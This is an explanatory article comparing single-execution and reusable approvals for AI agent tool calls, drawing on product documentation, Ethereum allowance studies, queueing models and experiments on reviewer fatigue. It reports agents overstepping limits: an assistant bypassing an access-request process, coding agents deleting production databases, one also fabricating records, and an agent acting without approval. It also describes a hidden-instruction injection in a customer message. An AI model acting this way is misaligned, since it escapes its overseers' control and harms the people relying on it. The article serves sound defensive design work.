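# Single-Execution and Reusable Approvals for Automated Actions

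## What one approval covers and what it means to reuse it

An approval is a recorded decision by a person that lets an automated system carry out an action it has proposed. For example, a supervisor releases a payment, or a phone owner lets an app use the camera. AI agents have drawn new attention to approvals. In these programs, a language model chooses the next step and then calls tools, which are software functions that send an email, run a command or move money. Many agents wait for a person's approval before a risky step, but products differ a great deal in how much one approval covers.

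An execution is one instance of carrying out an action, including its effect on the world. A single-execution approval can authorise at most one execution, while a reusable approval can authorise several. A reusable approval may be limited by the number of executions, a date or an amount of money, or it may have no limit.

A shop's support agent can call a refund tool. A customer writes that her parcel arrived broken, and the agent asks to refund 80 dollars on order 1001. A staff member could approve that one refund, approve refunds of up to 80 dollars for a day, or approve the refund tool permanently. The agent pays out the same 80 dollars in each case, and the choice only makes a difference when it tries to make a second refund.

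### From the proposal to the refund

The agent proposes an action through a tool call, which contains the name of the tool and its arguments, here an order number and an amount. An enforcement point, a component outside the agent's control, has to catch the call before it reaches the payment system and look for an approval. If the agent could overrule this component, it could act without approval. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, and instructions in the prompt affect only what the model tries to do.

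Designs differ in how they stop a call for approval. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) lets the agent write its code first, then scans the code for sensitive tools and halts if it finds one. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) has the runtime save the whole call as a snapshot (tool, parameters, the records they refer to, a risk assessment), send a request to the approver, and run the saved snapshot if the approver agrees. The agent can do other work in the meantime, which is one good reason to have the snapshot. An hour may pass before anyone looks at the refund, and if the agent then had to write the call again, it might use a different order or amount.

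The approval must also be bound to this refund, which means tying it to the action's details so that it is invalid for any others. This is usually done with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from data that in practice changes if the data changes. In UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, the approval record holds the digest of the proposed action, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry 15 minutes later, and a nonce, which is a random value that the system accepts only once. Just before execution, the enforcement point computes the digest of the actual call, compares it with the recorded one, checks that the approval has not expired, and marks the nonce as used. Marking an approval, or one of its permitted uses, as used is called consumption. Presenting it again afterwards is a replay, which the enforcement point refuses. It also refuses a call to refund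 800 dollars, or to refund order 1002, because the digests don't match.

The slides add a recheck just before the action runs. In their example, a person approves a make-up quiz for one student on the basis that the student has made no attempts and the quiz is still unpublished. If either fact has changed, the software stops and prepares a new request. For the refund, it would confirm that order 1001 still shows as paid and that nobody has already refunded it another way. It would then issue the refund and write a receipt of the observed effect, so that staff can check what the agent reported against the payment system.

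Suppose the payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost, so the agent tries again. A strict enforcement point would treat the retry as a replay, and a lax one might pay the customer twice. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a receiver recognise a repeated request and perform it only once. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical employee has an assistant request access to a dashboard. The request system accepts her confirmed submission once and returns a tracking number. If the reply times out, an identical retry from the same caller returns the original number without creating a second request. A different dashboard or a higher access level needs a fresh confirmation. This is a design and a proposed test, without measurements,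 but it shows why executions and messages should be counted separately, since a retry that causes no new effect doesn't use up the approval.

### Four separate limits

An approval's scope is the set of actions it covers, defined by tool, target, arguments and conditions. It helps to treat conditions separately because they can change while the action stays the same. Any approval then has four limits to settle: which actions it covers, how many executions it allows, when it expires, and under what conditions it applies. People often settle one of these and assume that the others are settled too. A reuse policy is the machine-readable rule for how often, how long and for what an approval may be used.

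The narrowest approval the staff member can give covers one refund of 80 dollars on order 1001, made within a few minutes, provided nobody has refunded the order already.

An approval for refunds of up to 80 dollars each for one day limits the size of each refund and sets an end time, but it doesn't specify which orders can be refunded or how many refunds can be made. The 80-dollar limit restricts the approval's scope without capping the total. Fifty refunds of 80 dollars, or 4,000 dollars in all, would fall within the approval. So would ten 80-dollar refunds on a single 800-dollar order, unless the policy also caps the total per order.

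A permanent approval of the refund tool specifies only which tool the agent may use. Next March, the agent can still refund any amount on any order, and the person who gave the approval may have left the company.

"Allow for this session" is a common example of the same confusion. *Permission modes*, the data company Snowflake's documentation of its agent's prompts, defines the session option as skipping further prompts for a given tool in the current chat. The approval ends with the chat, but it doesn't limit how many times the agent can use the tool or with what arguments. Even the end point may not be final. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, doesn't carry permissions into a new session but keeps old sessions in its history. Reopening an old session restores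 its permissions, so they remain available for as long as the user keeps returning to it.

"Allow once" has the opposite weakness, because it limits the number of executions but may not fix the action. If the enforcement point records the approval only by tool name, the next refund call will pass whatever its arguments. Even approving an exact command can leave the action open. A developer who allows `npm test` once allows whatever test script the project contains when the command runs. Approving a goal leaves even more open. The bad example in the UT Austin slides is an instruction to fix grades and notify everyone, where the agent discovers the targets, values and recipients during execution, so a single use of the approval could email a whole class.

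Vuppala argues that the record should state what the employee saw, and that the approval should cover only that. If the prompt shows only "Refund tool: allow?", the employee has not decided on the order or the amount, even if the approval is tied to an exact digest of order 1001 and 80 dollars.

What counts as one use is debatable. Refunding an order might take separate calls to look it up, pay the customer and email them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls may implement a single decision by the user, and holds that a new call within that decision's scope need not require a new approval. That seems right for the lookup and the email, if the approver could have foreseen them, but it would be wrong for a second payment. Someone also has to judge whether a call belongs to the decision, and if the agent does so, it regains control over the limit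 on its own actions.

### Where familiar designs fall

On phones, a one-time permission can cover more than one use. Since Android 11, the dialog for location, microphone or camera has offered "Only this time". According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, the app may then use the data while it is visible and for a short period after the user sends it to the background. If the app started a foreground service (a task that shows a persistent notification) while visible, access continues until that service stops. Android does not limit the number of uses in that time. In Briar's *Android 11*, a tester of the messaging app reported that he chose "Just this time" for camera and location, added a nearby contact, and was surprised that the phone did not ask again when he started to add another. The phone was working as documented. OpenHarmony, another operating system, has a similar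 option. According to OpenHarmony's *Requesting One-Time User Authorization*, the system withdraws the permission 10 seconds after the app is out of the foreground with no widget on the home screen and no continuing location task.

The Unix command `sudo` lets a permitted user run commands with administrator rights. After entering a password once, the user can run further commands without it for 5 minutes by default, according to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, with a separate record for each terminal. Debian's version, *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*, gives 15 minutes, so the exposure differs between machines. An administrator can set the window to zero to make `sudo` ask every time, as One Identity's *How to make sudo require a password for each attempt* describes. The analogy with approvals is imperfect because `sudo` records that the user proved who she was, and she normally types each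 command herself. The analogy is closer when a script or an agent runs in the same terminal while the window is open.

Most coding agents offer some version of three choices, which are to approve an action once, for the session, or always. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). In Claude Code, how long a "don't ask again" approval lasts depends on the kind of action. According to Anthropic's table, approval for a shell command is permanent in that project directory, while approval for a file edit lasts until the session ends.

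The saved pattern can be wider than the command that prompted it. When Claude Code needs approval to run `npm test`, the prompt includes an option to allow `npm test *` without further prompts, and the asterisk matches any text that follows. A single click can also save up to five rules, because Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts. However, Anthropic states that the lasting options appear only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

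| Design | Which actions | How many | Until when | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, "Only this time" | One app's use of camera, microphone or location | No limit | Shortly after the app leaves the screen, or when its service stops | App visible, or running a service it started while visible |
| `sudo`, default setting | Any command the user may run through `sudo` | No limit | 5 minutes (15 in one Debian release) | Same terminal |
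| Snowflake, "Allow once" | One call | One | That call | None stated |
| Snowflake, "Allow for session" | One tool, any arguments | No limit | End of the chat | Same chat |
| Codex, approval for the session | One type of action | No limit | End of the session | Same session |
| Claude Code, "don't ask again" for a command | Commands that match the saved pattern | No limit | Until someone removes the rule | Same repository |

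The count column has only two values, one and no limit. None of these designs lets a person approve five refunds and require a new approval for the sixth, although a shop manager could reasonably want to.

### How granular current agents' approvals are

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) catalogued 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They found runtime approval, where the agent stops and a person decides, in 15 of the 21 production systems, 4 of the 26 plugins and 5 of the 59 papers.

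They then sorted the approvals by granularity. Claude Code, Manus, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Windsurf and the four plugins request approval for each command. Copilot CLI can also accept one approval for a whole session. The developer framework LangChain and ChatGPT Actions request approval for each tool call, and the approval is tied to the tool rather than the literal command. Devin, a software-engineering agent, requests approval for a plan and later for the finished code change. Codex comes close to adjusting its prompts to risk, because it works without prompts inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and requests approval when an action would cross the boundary. Wang and colleagues give examples but no totals for each level, so the share of products at each is unknown, but they report that prompts about single commands or calls dominate in production.

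Their scale also mixes two of the four limits. "Per command" describes which actions an approval covers, and "per session" describes how long it lasts. Claude Code's "always allow" is listed under "per session", even though a saved command rule outlasts the session according to Anthropic's own documentation. The scale has no level for the number of executions.

In the survey, the most common approval prompt in production lets the user answer yes or no and have that answer remembered for the session or permanently. Vendors offer this option to relieve approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. An agent that starts by asking about each command may therefore stop asking about most of them after an afternoon's work, so its place on the granularity scale describes early use better than later use. The survey relies on public documentation, and one researcher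 coded 80 percent of the material, with spot-checks by another. This is reasonable for an overview of the field but weak support for fine comparisons between products.

Michael and Roesner checked a smaller group of systems by hand. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked them to approve every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance, so its approvals worked like single-execution approvals. The Claude chatbot was less predictable. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. No person had made a recorded decision about that draft, so there was no approval whose scope could be limited.

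## Why one approval should authorise only one execution

Most of the products described above let one approval cover many executions. There are five arguments of varying strength for allowing only one. Several of them support an expiry time or a spending cap at least as well as they support a limit of one execution.

### Standing authority

An agent can use a reusable approval at any time, including when an attacker has manipulated the agent or the agent has made a mistake. Any authority the agent holds could then be used for the wrong action, so it should hold as little as possible. A single-execution approval gives the agent no further authority once it has been used.

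Coetzee (2026) argues in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* that an agent whose credential carries a role always has the full authority of that role, and so does anyone who manipulates the agent through a poisoned document or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. Coetzee proposes tokens that each cover one declared action and expire within seconds. The proposal is an individual's draft for the body that writes internet standards, not a standard.

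Suppose a customer's message to the shop contains hidden text that tells the agent to refund three other orders. If a staff member has permanently approved the refund tool, the agent can pay all three before anyone looks. If every refund needs its own approval, the staff member first sees three refund requests for orders that nobody has complained about.

An agent trying to complete a task can cause similar trouble without an attacker. In Biometric Update, Vuppala describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

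However, single execution doesn't help if the approved action is itself harmful, as Coetzee concedes about the tokens. If the hidden text leads the agent to propose a refund on order 1002, with a plausible story about a broken parcel, the staff member may well approve it. The enforcement point will then carry out the refund as approved.

Limiting an approval to one execution also doesn't limit what that execution can do. PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, lost its production database when a coding agent tried to fix a credentials problem on its own initiative. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used a token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions. One call deleted the storage volume, which also held the backups. A single-use token with the same permissions wouldn't have saved the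 database, because the agent needed only one call, but a reusable token restricted to its intended function presumably would have.

An approval to use the refund tool once, with any arguments, exposes a shop to the largest refund the payment system will accept, perhaps 2,000 dollars, whereas a reusable approval for up to five refunds of 20 dollars each exposes it to 100 dollars. The argument for single-execution approvals therefore supports giving the agent as little total authority as the work allows, and limiting the number of executions is only one way to do that.

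### Reasons that no longer hold

People approve actions based on the facts they know at the time. Those facts can change, and the longer the gap between approval and execution, the more likely it is that the original reason no longer holds. A reusable approval permits later executions, so it will tend to permit some that the approver would refuse by then.

In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes a hypothetical employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery after seeing the supplier, the quantity and the maximum price. Only two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping destination. Tsipursky argues that such a change should cancel the approval, and that an approval for one payment shouldn't remain available for another just because the employee is still logged in.

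At the shop, a staff member might approve refunds of up to 80 dollars for the whole day because a courier dropped a pallet of parcels that morning. By three o'clock the courier has agreed to compensate the customers directly. The agent keeps paying refunds, and some customers receive their money twice.

But an unused single-execution approval also goes out of date. If the staff member approves one refund at nine and the agent doesn't issue it until three, the courier may have already paid that customer. An expiry time and a recheck of the relevant facts would solve this, and a shop can add both to a reusable approval. A day-long approval that requires a check of the courier's payments before each refund is safer than a single-execution approval without any checks.

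That reply is mostly right, but software can only recheck the facts that somebody wrote down. Nobody would have listed "the courier hasn't offered compensation" as a condition at nine in the morning. A person reviewing a new request at three might remember the courier's call. So new approvals can catch problems that rechecks miss, mainly where the relevant circumstances are hard to list in advance.

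### Small effects that add up

When a staff member considers an 80-dollar refund, she weighs 80 dollars, not the shop's refunds for the month, against an unhappy customer. A reusable approval applies her judgement of that one refund to others she never saw, and the shop can end up with a total that nobody approved. If the agent needs a new approval each time, a person at least has a chance to notice before the total grows.

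But deciding on each refund separately doesn't mean anyone has decided on the total either. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users describe a task and tools ask for confirmation of individual operations, but the harm appears in the overall outcome. A record might show 47 approvals without showing their combined effect. Thirty refunds of 80 dollars, approved by different people on different shifts, come to 2,400 dollars, though each may have looked reasonable.

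Huang's main example is an investor who spent days building a software prototype with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted 1,206 executive records on the ninth day and also fabricated 4,000 user records. Huang attributes the outcome to a sequence of many unchallenged operations. UT Austin's slides fit that explanation less well, because they attribute the deletion to one destructive database command that no person saw before it ran. If so, a single approval request showing the exact command might have prevented the deletion.

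Accumulation is the weakest of the five arguments for single execution, because a daily cap on refunds or a running total on the approval screen addresses the problem directly, whether or not the approval is reusable.

### A record of each decision

If each approval authorises only one execution, then for every effect in the log, a named person approved that particular effect. Suppose the shop's accountant asks next March why the customer on order 1042 received 80 dollars. She can find out who approved the refund, when, and what the prompt showed. If the approval had been permanent, she would find the name of someone who allowed the refund tool months earlier and may never have seen order 1042.

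The record is worse if the agent uses a shared administrator account. Vuppala points out that the log then contains only the account's name, so nobody can tell who wanted a change or whether anyone approved it. To fix this, Coetzee proposes a signed receipt for every decision, including refusals. It would contain a digest of the token presented, the policy version and the time, but no personal data.

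A reusable approval can also have an identifier, which the enforcement point can record with every execution. The accountant could then trace all the refunds to one approval and learn who set the rule, but not whether anyone considered this particular refund. That may be enough for 80 dollars, but it is less satisfactory for a dismissal letter or a bank transfer, where someone may later have to explain the specific decision.

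Even a perfect one-to-one record of approvals and executions doesn't show that anybody thought about the requests. Someone who approves 50 refunds without reading them still leaves 50 complete entries, which could make the shop more confident in its controls than it should be.

### Nothing left to revoke

Someone has to keep a list of reusable approvals, review them and withdraw the ones that are no longer needed. This work is easy to neglect because nothing visible happens when an old approval stays in place. A single-execution approval needs no upkeep after use. If ten staff members each permanently approve six tools, the shop has 60 live approvals to look after. If they approve each action separately instead, the only approvals left at the end of the day are for actions the agent hasn't carried out yet.

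An expiry time has much the same effect. An approval that ends at midnight doesn't need anyone to withdraw it the next morning, even if the agent has used it 40 times. The argument is therefore strongest against approvals with no end date. How much the argument matters depends on whether people withdraw approvals they no longer need, and there is good evidence on this from outside AI.

### Token allowances on Ethereum

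Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, that also runs programs called smart contracts. Most currencies on it are tokens that follow the ERC20 standard. Each token has its own contract, which keeps a table of balances and a table of allowances. An allowance is the amount a particular application may spend from a particular user's balance.

To trade 80 tokens on an exchange, a user calls the token's `approve` function with the exchange's address and an allowance, which is the most the exchange may transfer. The exchange then calls `transferFrom` to move the tokens. The token contract checks that the allowance and the user's balance are each at least 80, and subtracts 80 from both.

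The user pays a network fee for every approval. To avoid paying it before each trade, she can grant an unlimited allowance, usually by entering the largest number the field can hold. If she grants exactly 80 tokens instead, the trade reduces the allowance to zero, and the exchange needs a new approval for the next trade. An exact allowance is therefore similar to a single-execution approval, but it limits the total amount rather than the number of transfers, so the exchange could take the 80 tokens in eight transfers of 10.

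Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, measured the exposure that an allowance creates with a simple formula:

*amount at risk = min(allowance, balance)*

Suppose the user had 1,000 tokens before she traded 80. With an exact allowance, the amount at risk after the trade is min(0, 920) = 0. With an unlimited allowance, it is 920. If she then receives another 5,000 tokens next month, the amount at risk rises to 5,920, even though she has approved nothing new.

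### How people used their allowances

Wang and colleagues examined every Ethereum transaction up to 31 July 2021 and identified 25.4 million approvals. About 60 percent were unlimited in the strict sense, meaning they were for the maximum possible number or the token's entire supply. Another 23 percent were for amounts large enough to be unlimited in practice.

This result partly reflects interface defaults, so it does not show a considered preference for unlimited approvals. The team also tested the interfaces of 22 applications and 9 wallets, the programs in which users hold their tokens and confirm transactions. All 22 applications requested an unlimited allowance by default. Only 5 of the 31 interfaces let the user change the amount, and only 3 explained the mechanism adequately. Two applications displayed the exact amount of the trade but then prepared an unlimited approval. One exchange,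 Uniswap V2, accounted for 35 percent of all approvals, so its default had a large effect on the total.

For ten common combinations of application and token, the team traced what users did after approving. They found about 1.5 million sequences of approvals and transfers:

| What the user did | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| Approved once, and the application spent once | 46% |
| Approved once, and the application spent several times | 30% |
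| Approved, and the application never spent | 20% |
| Other patterns | 4% |

More than 99 percent of the sequences in the first two rows began with an unlimited allowance, which permits any number of uses. Nearly half of all the sequences involved a single use, almost always under such an allowance. Some of these users will have traded again after July 2021, so the share that never needed a reusable approval is somewhat lower. Users approved just the amount spent, or withdrew the allowance afterwards, in only 0.2 percent of sequences.

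Withdrawals were also rare in the full dataset. Only 2.4 percent of the 4.9 million users had ever cancelled an allowance, while 60 percent had granted at least one unlimited allowance. This is the best support for the argument that users rarely clean up old approvals, although cancelling an allowance means setting it to zero, which costs another fee, and that probably explains part of the low rate.

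The study classed 22 percent of users of three major tokens as at high risk of theft, which is its most quoted figure. It counted users as high risk if they held tokens that some application had an allowance to spend, regardless of how trustworthy the application was or how much money was involved. The figure therefore measures exposure rather than the probability of a loss.

### What attackers stole

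Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues (2025), in *Approve Once, Regret Forever*, studied the contracts that users approve to spend their tokens. They counted 78.6 million approvals up to March 2024, covering about 411,000 contracts. Their tool searched for contracts that a stranger could use to transfer other people's approved tokens. It flagged 32,582 as potentially vulnerable and produced a working attack in simulation against 410, or roughly one in a thousand of all approved contracts. They estimate that attackers have stolen more than 65 million dollars through such flaws since 2020.

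Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a trusted program to misuse its privileges. The user approved a legitimate application, but it still moved her tokens to a thief. An agent that follows hidden instructions in an email fails in much the same way.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of one-time and reusable approvals comes from Matcha Meta, a trading application that finds prices through several other services. Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack* explains that, by default, the application passes approvals through an intermediate contract that lets a service use them for one trade only. Users could turn this setting off and approve a service directly. On 25 January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SwapNet, one of those services. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* reports that 18 users who had turned the setting off lost $13.43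 million, while those who had kept one-time approval were not at risk. The Block's *Matcha Meta users hit in $13.4 million SwapNet contract exploit* (2026) reported 20 victims.

Users chose their own settings, so this wasn't an experiment, and one person accounted for about 13.34 million dollars of the loss. The size of the loss is therefore weak evidence about typical users. It is much clearer how the theft worked, because the thief needed an allowance to SwapNet and users on the default setting had not granted one. Matcha Meta has an interest in defending its default, but it also removed the option to turn that setting off, which suggests that it believes its own account.

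People who had approved SwapNet for an exact amount but never used the approval were also exposed, so a narrow approval still needs an expiry time. One-time approval also depends on the intermediate contract, which all of Matcha Meta's transactions now pass through. A serious flaw in that contract could affect far more people than the SwapNet flaw did.

Other thefts show that an approval can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. Revoke.cash's *Approval Hacks & Exploits* lists BarnBridge, a financial service that shut down in 2023. In July 2026, an attacker bought control of the abandoned project and took about 777,000 dollars from wallets that still had allowances to it. In January 2024, attackers stole about 3.3 million dollars through Socket, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, three days after its developers added a faulty feature. Anyone who approved Socket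 before that change had approved a contract without the flaw.

Revoke.cash, which sells tools for withdrawing allowances, reports that thefts through approvals have totalled more than 356 million dollars since 2020. Not all of these losses came from reuse, because some thieves used fake or hijacked websites to obtain new approvals. In the largest incident that Wang and colleagues list, a loss of 120 million dollars at a service called Badger, attackers altered the website so that users approved the attackers' addresses. An exact allowance might have reduced that loss, but the harm came from granting the approval, which the attackers needed to use only once.

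Some services also need standing allowances to work. A lending service, for example, has to move the lender's tokens whenever a borrower arrives, even if the lender is asleep. Ruaro and colleagues note that the obvious alternative, handing over all the tokens in advance, would be riskier. With an allowance, the tokens stay in the lender's account until someone borrows them, and the lender can withdraw the allowance even if the service has stopped working.

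### How far this applies to AI agents

The loss figures don't predict how often agents will misuse reusable approvals. Balances and allowances on Ethereum are public, so a thief can wait for a large sum to become available, as Matcha Meta thinks the SwapNet attacker did, but a shop's approvals are normally in a private database. A flawed contract also behaves predictably once an attacker knows how to exploit it, whereas a language model may follow a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next time. Finally, a contract can subtract token amounts, but sending an email or deleting a file involves no comparable amount, so the enforcement point has to count executions and check their details.

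The findings about people probably carry over to agents, at least in part. Ethereum users mostly accepted the default and rarely withdrew approvals they no longer needed, even though their own money was at stake. There is little reason to expect more diligence from an employee who clicks "always allow" on a company's agent. People might be somewhat more willing to withdraw an approval given to an agent, though, because doing so doesn't usually cost a fee.

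In one reported incident, an agent acted on a person's earlier approval. In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and sent the buyer Robb's pickup address. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Robb later realised he had set the permission to "Always". He had thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

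This second-hand account describes a small loss of control that has as much to do with the approval's scope as with its reuse. Robb apparently didn't understand that his approval covered accepting an offer or giving out his address, and a clearer prompt alone might have prevented the misunderstanding. A single-execution approval that showed the buyer, the price and the address would have let him decide on this particular sale, but he would also have had to respond every time Muse was about to accept an offer.

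## What it costs to ask a person every time

A keyboard seller like Robb would lose only a few seconds by answering a prompt about each offer. The burden is much greater for a shop that handles hundreds of refunds, or for a developer whose agent runs commands all day. Single-execution approvals take up the reviewer's time, delay the work while the agent waits, and wear down the reviewer's attention. These problems are connected, because a reviewer can save time and shorten the delay by reading less carefully.

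### The queue in front of the reviewer

Suppose one staff member reviews all the agent's requests and spends 30 seconds on each. At 60 requests an hour, the reviews take half her time. If she earns 24 dollars an hour, each review costs 20 cents, which is little for an 80-dollar refund but a lot for an order lookup that the agent may repeat several times per customer.

The delay is less obvious, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of requests. If requests arrive at an average rate λ and each takes an average time t to review, the share of time the reviewer is busy is

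*ρ = λt*

Let T be the average time from a request's arrival to the decision. Since requests arrive at rate λ and each stays for T, a new request finds λT others ahead of it on average. Each of those takes t, and the new request then needs its own t, so

*T = λTt + t*, which gives *T = t / (1 − ρ)*

With t = 30 seconds, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time from arrival to decision |
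|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing requests from 60 to 108 adds 80 percent to the work but makes each request take five times as long. At 120 requests, the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing.

This is M/M/1, the simplest standard queueing model. It assumes one reviewer who is always available and takes requests in order. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. The results are long-run averages. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the figure for 108 requests would fall from 5 minutes to 2.75. Requests that arrive in bursts would raise it.

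The assumption that the reviewer is always available matters most in practice. If she takes an hour's lunch while 60 requests an hour arrive, she returns to a backlog of 60 and needs another hour to clear it while handling new requests. At 108 requests an hour, she returns to a backlog of 108 and has capacity for only 12 extra requests an hour, so clearing it takes nine hours. Each request may also take her longer than the 30 seconds she spends reading it. If putting down her other work adds 10 seconds, the average time per request at 60 requests an hour, including waiting, doubles to 2 minutes.

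The model also assumes that requests keep arriving however long the queue is. If agents stop until they get an answer, each can have only one request waiting, so the queue can't be longer than the number of agents, but the agents sit idle while they wait. Suppose ten agents each need an approval after every 3 minutes of work. One reviewer can answer each agent at most once every 5 minutes, so every agent is idle for at least 2 minutes out of 5.

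At 108 requests an hour, hiring a second reviewer would cut the average wait for a decision from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds. The first reviewer could cut it to 14 seconds at no extra cost by spending 10 seconds on each request instead of 30, but she would no longer be checking the order numbers, and the shop's speed figures would not show that.

### How many requests agents make

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent products, note that one request to a coding agent, such as reorganising a login module, can trigger dozens of approval prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its own staff's use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without needing approval. Under manual approval, each of the remaining 720 would have interrupted the user.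 At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would have taken six hours.

There are few direct measurements of how much work is lost to the delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who adopted a mode that replaces most prompts with automated checks, users of the mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). People who choose such a mode may have been more productive already, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value, so the effect of removing the prompts could be much smaller.

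### What a high approval rate proves

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code permission prompts. *How we contain Claude across products*, also from Anthropic, repeats the figure and warns of approval fatigue. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of prompts behind either figure or explain the increase, which could reflect better-behaved agents, different users or less careful users.

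A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who reads every word and never makes a mistake approves 99 percent, while one who never reads approves 100 percent. That one-point difference is too small to detect from the overall rate without knowing which requests were harmful.

OpenAI uses a separate AI agent to decide whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. The agent approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, more than the 97 percent that people approve in Claude Code. It doesn't get bored, so boredom can't explain its rate. The two products send different requests for review, but the comparison shows that an attentive reviewer could approve 97 percent of requests.

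Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic also cites this difference as evidence that people click through prompts by reflex. People evidently do read plans, but the gap would exist even if they read prompts with equal care. A plan contains many choices a user may want to change, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for a revision, whereas a command that lists files often gives the user nothing to object to.

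A better test is to plant requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for firms that claim a person controls their agents. Reviewers receive proposals with material errors, and the system blocks each test action before it takes effect. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and how good a sample of the reviews was. If nobody catches the errors, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the firm claims in its policy.

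### Testing whether people notice

Long before anyone supervised an AI agent, research on security warnings had found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. The closest thing to a direct test for agents is an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

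In the test, 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It caught 800 that people had approved, while people caught 6 that it had allowed, and both missed 110. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

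The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell sharply, from 17 to 5 percent, but even at the start of the session they missed five out of six. Fatigue therefore explains only a small part of the failure.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, and wiping a test environment wouldn't have harmed them, so developers at work may well do better. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to fatigue. Anthropic also ran the experiment to justify making its automated check the default. Still, the sample is large, the outcome is simple to count, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too wide for these problems to explain entirely.

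People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and a second had a model review the actions. A third group set standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

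The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action. Its members chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules, then approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them up.

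From these numbers, the group with rules blocked about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, and the group that approved each action blocked roughly 60 percent. The latter is far above the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants had just practised on examples from each category, saw at most 18 prompts, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to daily work with an agent. Yan's result is also evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful, although the three designs differed in several ways and it's unclear from the experiment why the group with rules approved so much.

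Supervision also helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied people watching agents operate websites with manipulative designs. Oversight made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. An approval prompt narrows attention in the same way, so the staff member who checks the amount and the order number may never look at the customer's history.

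### Evidence from working developers

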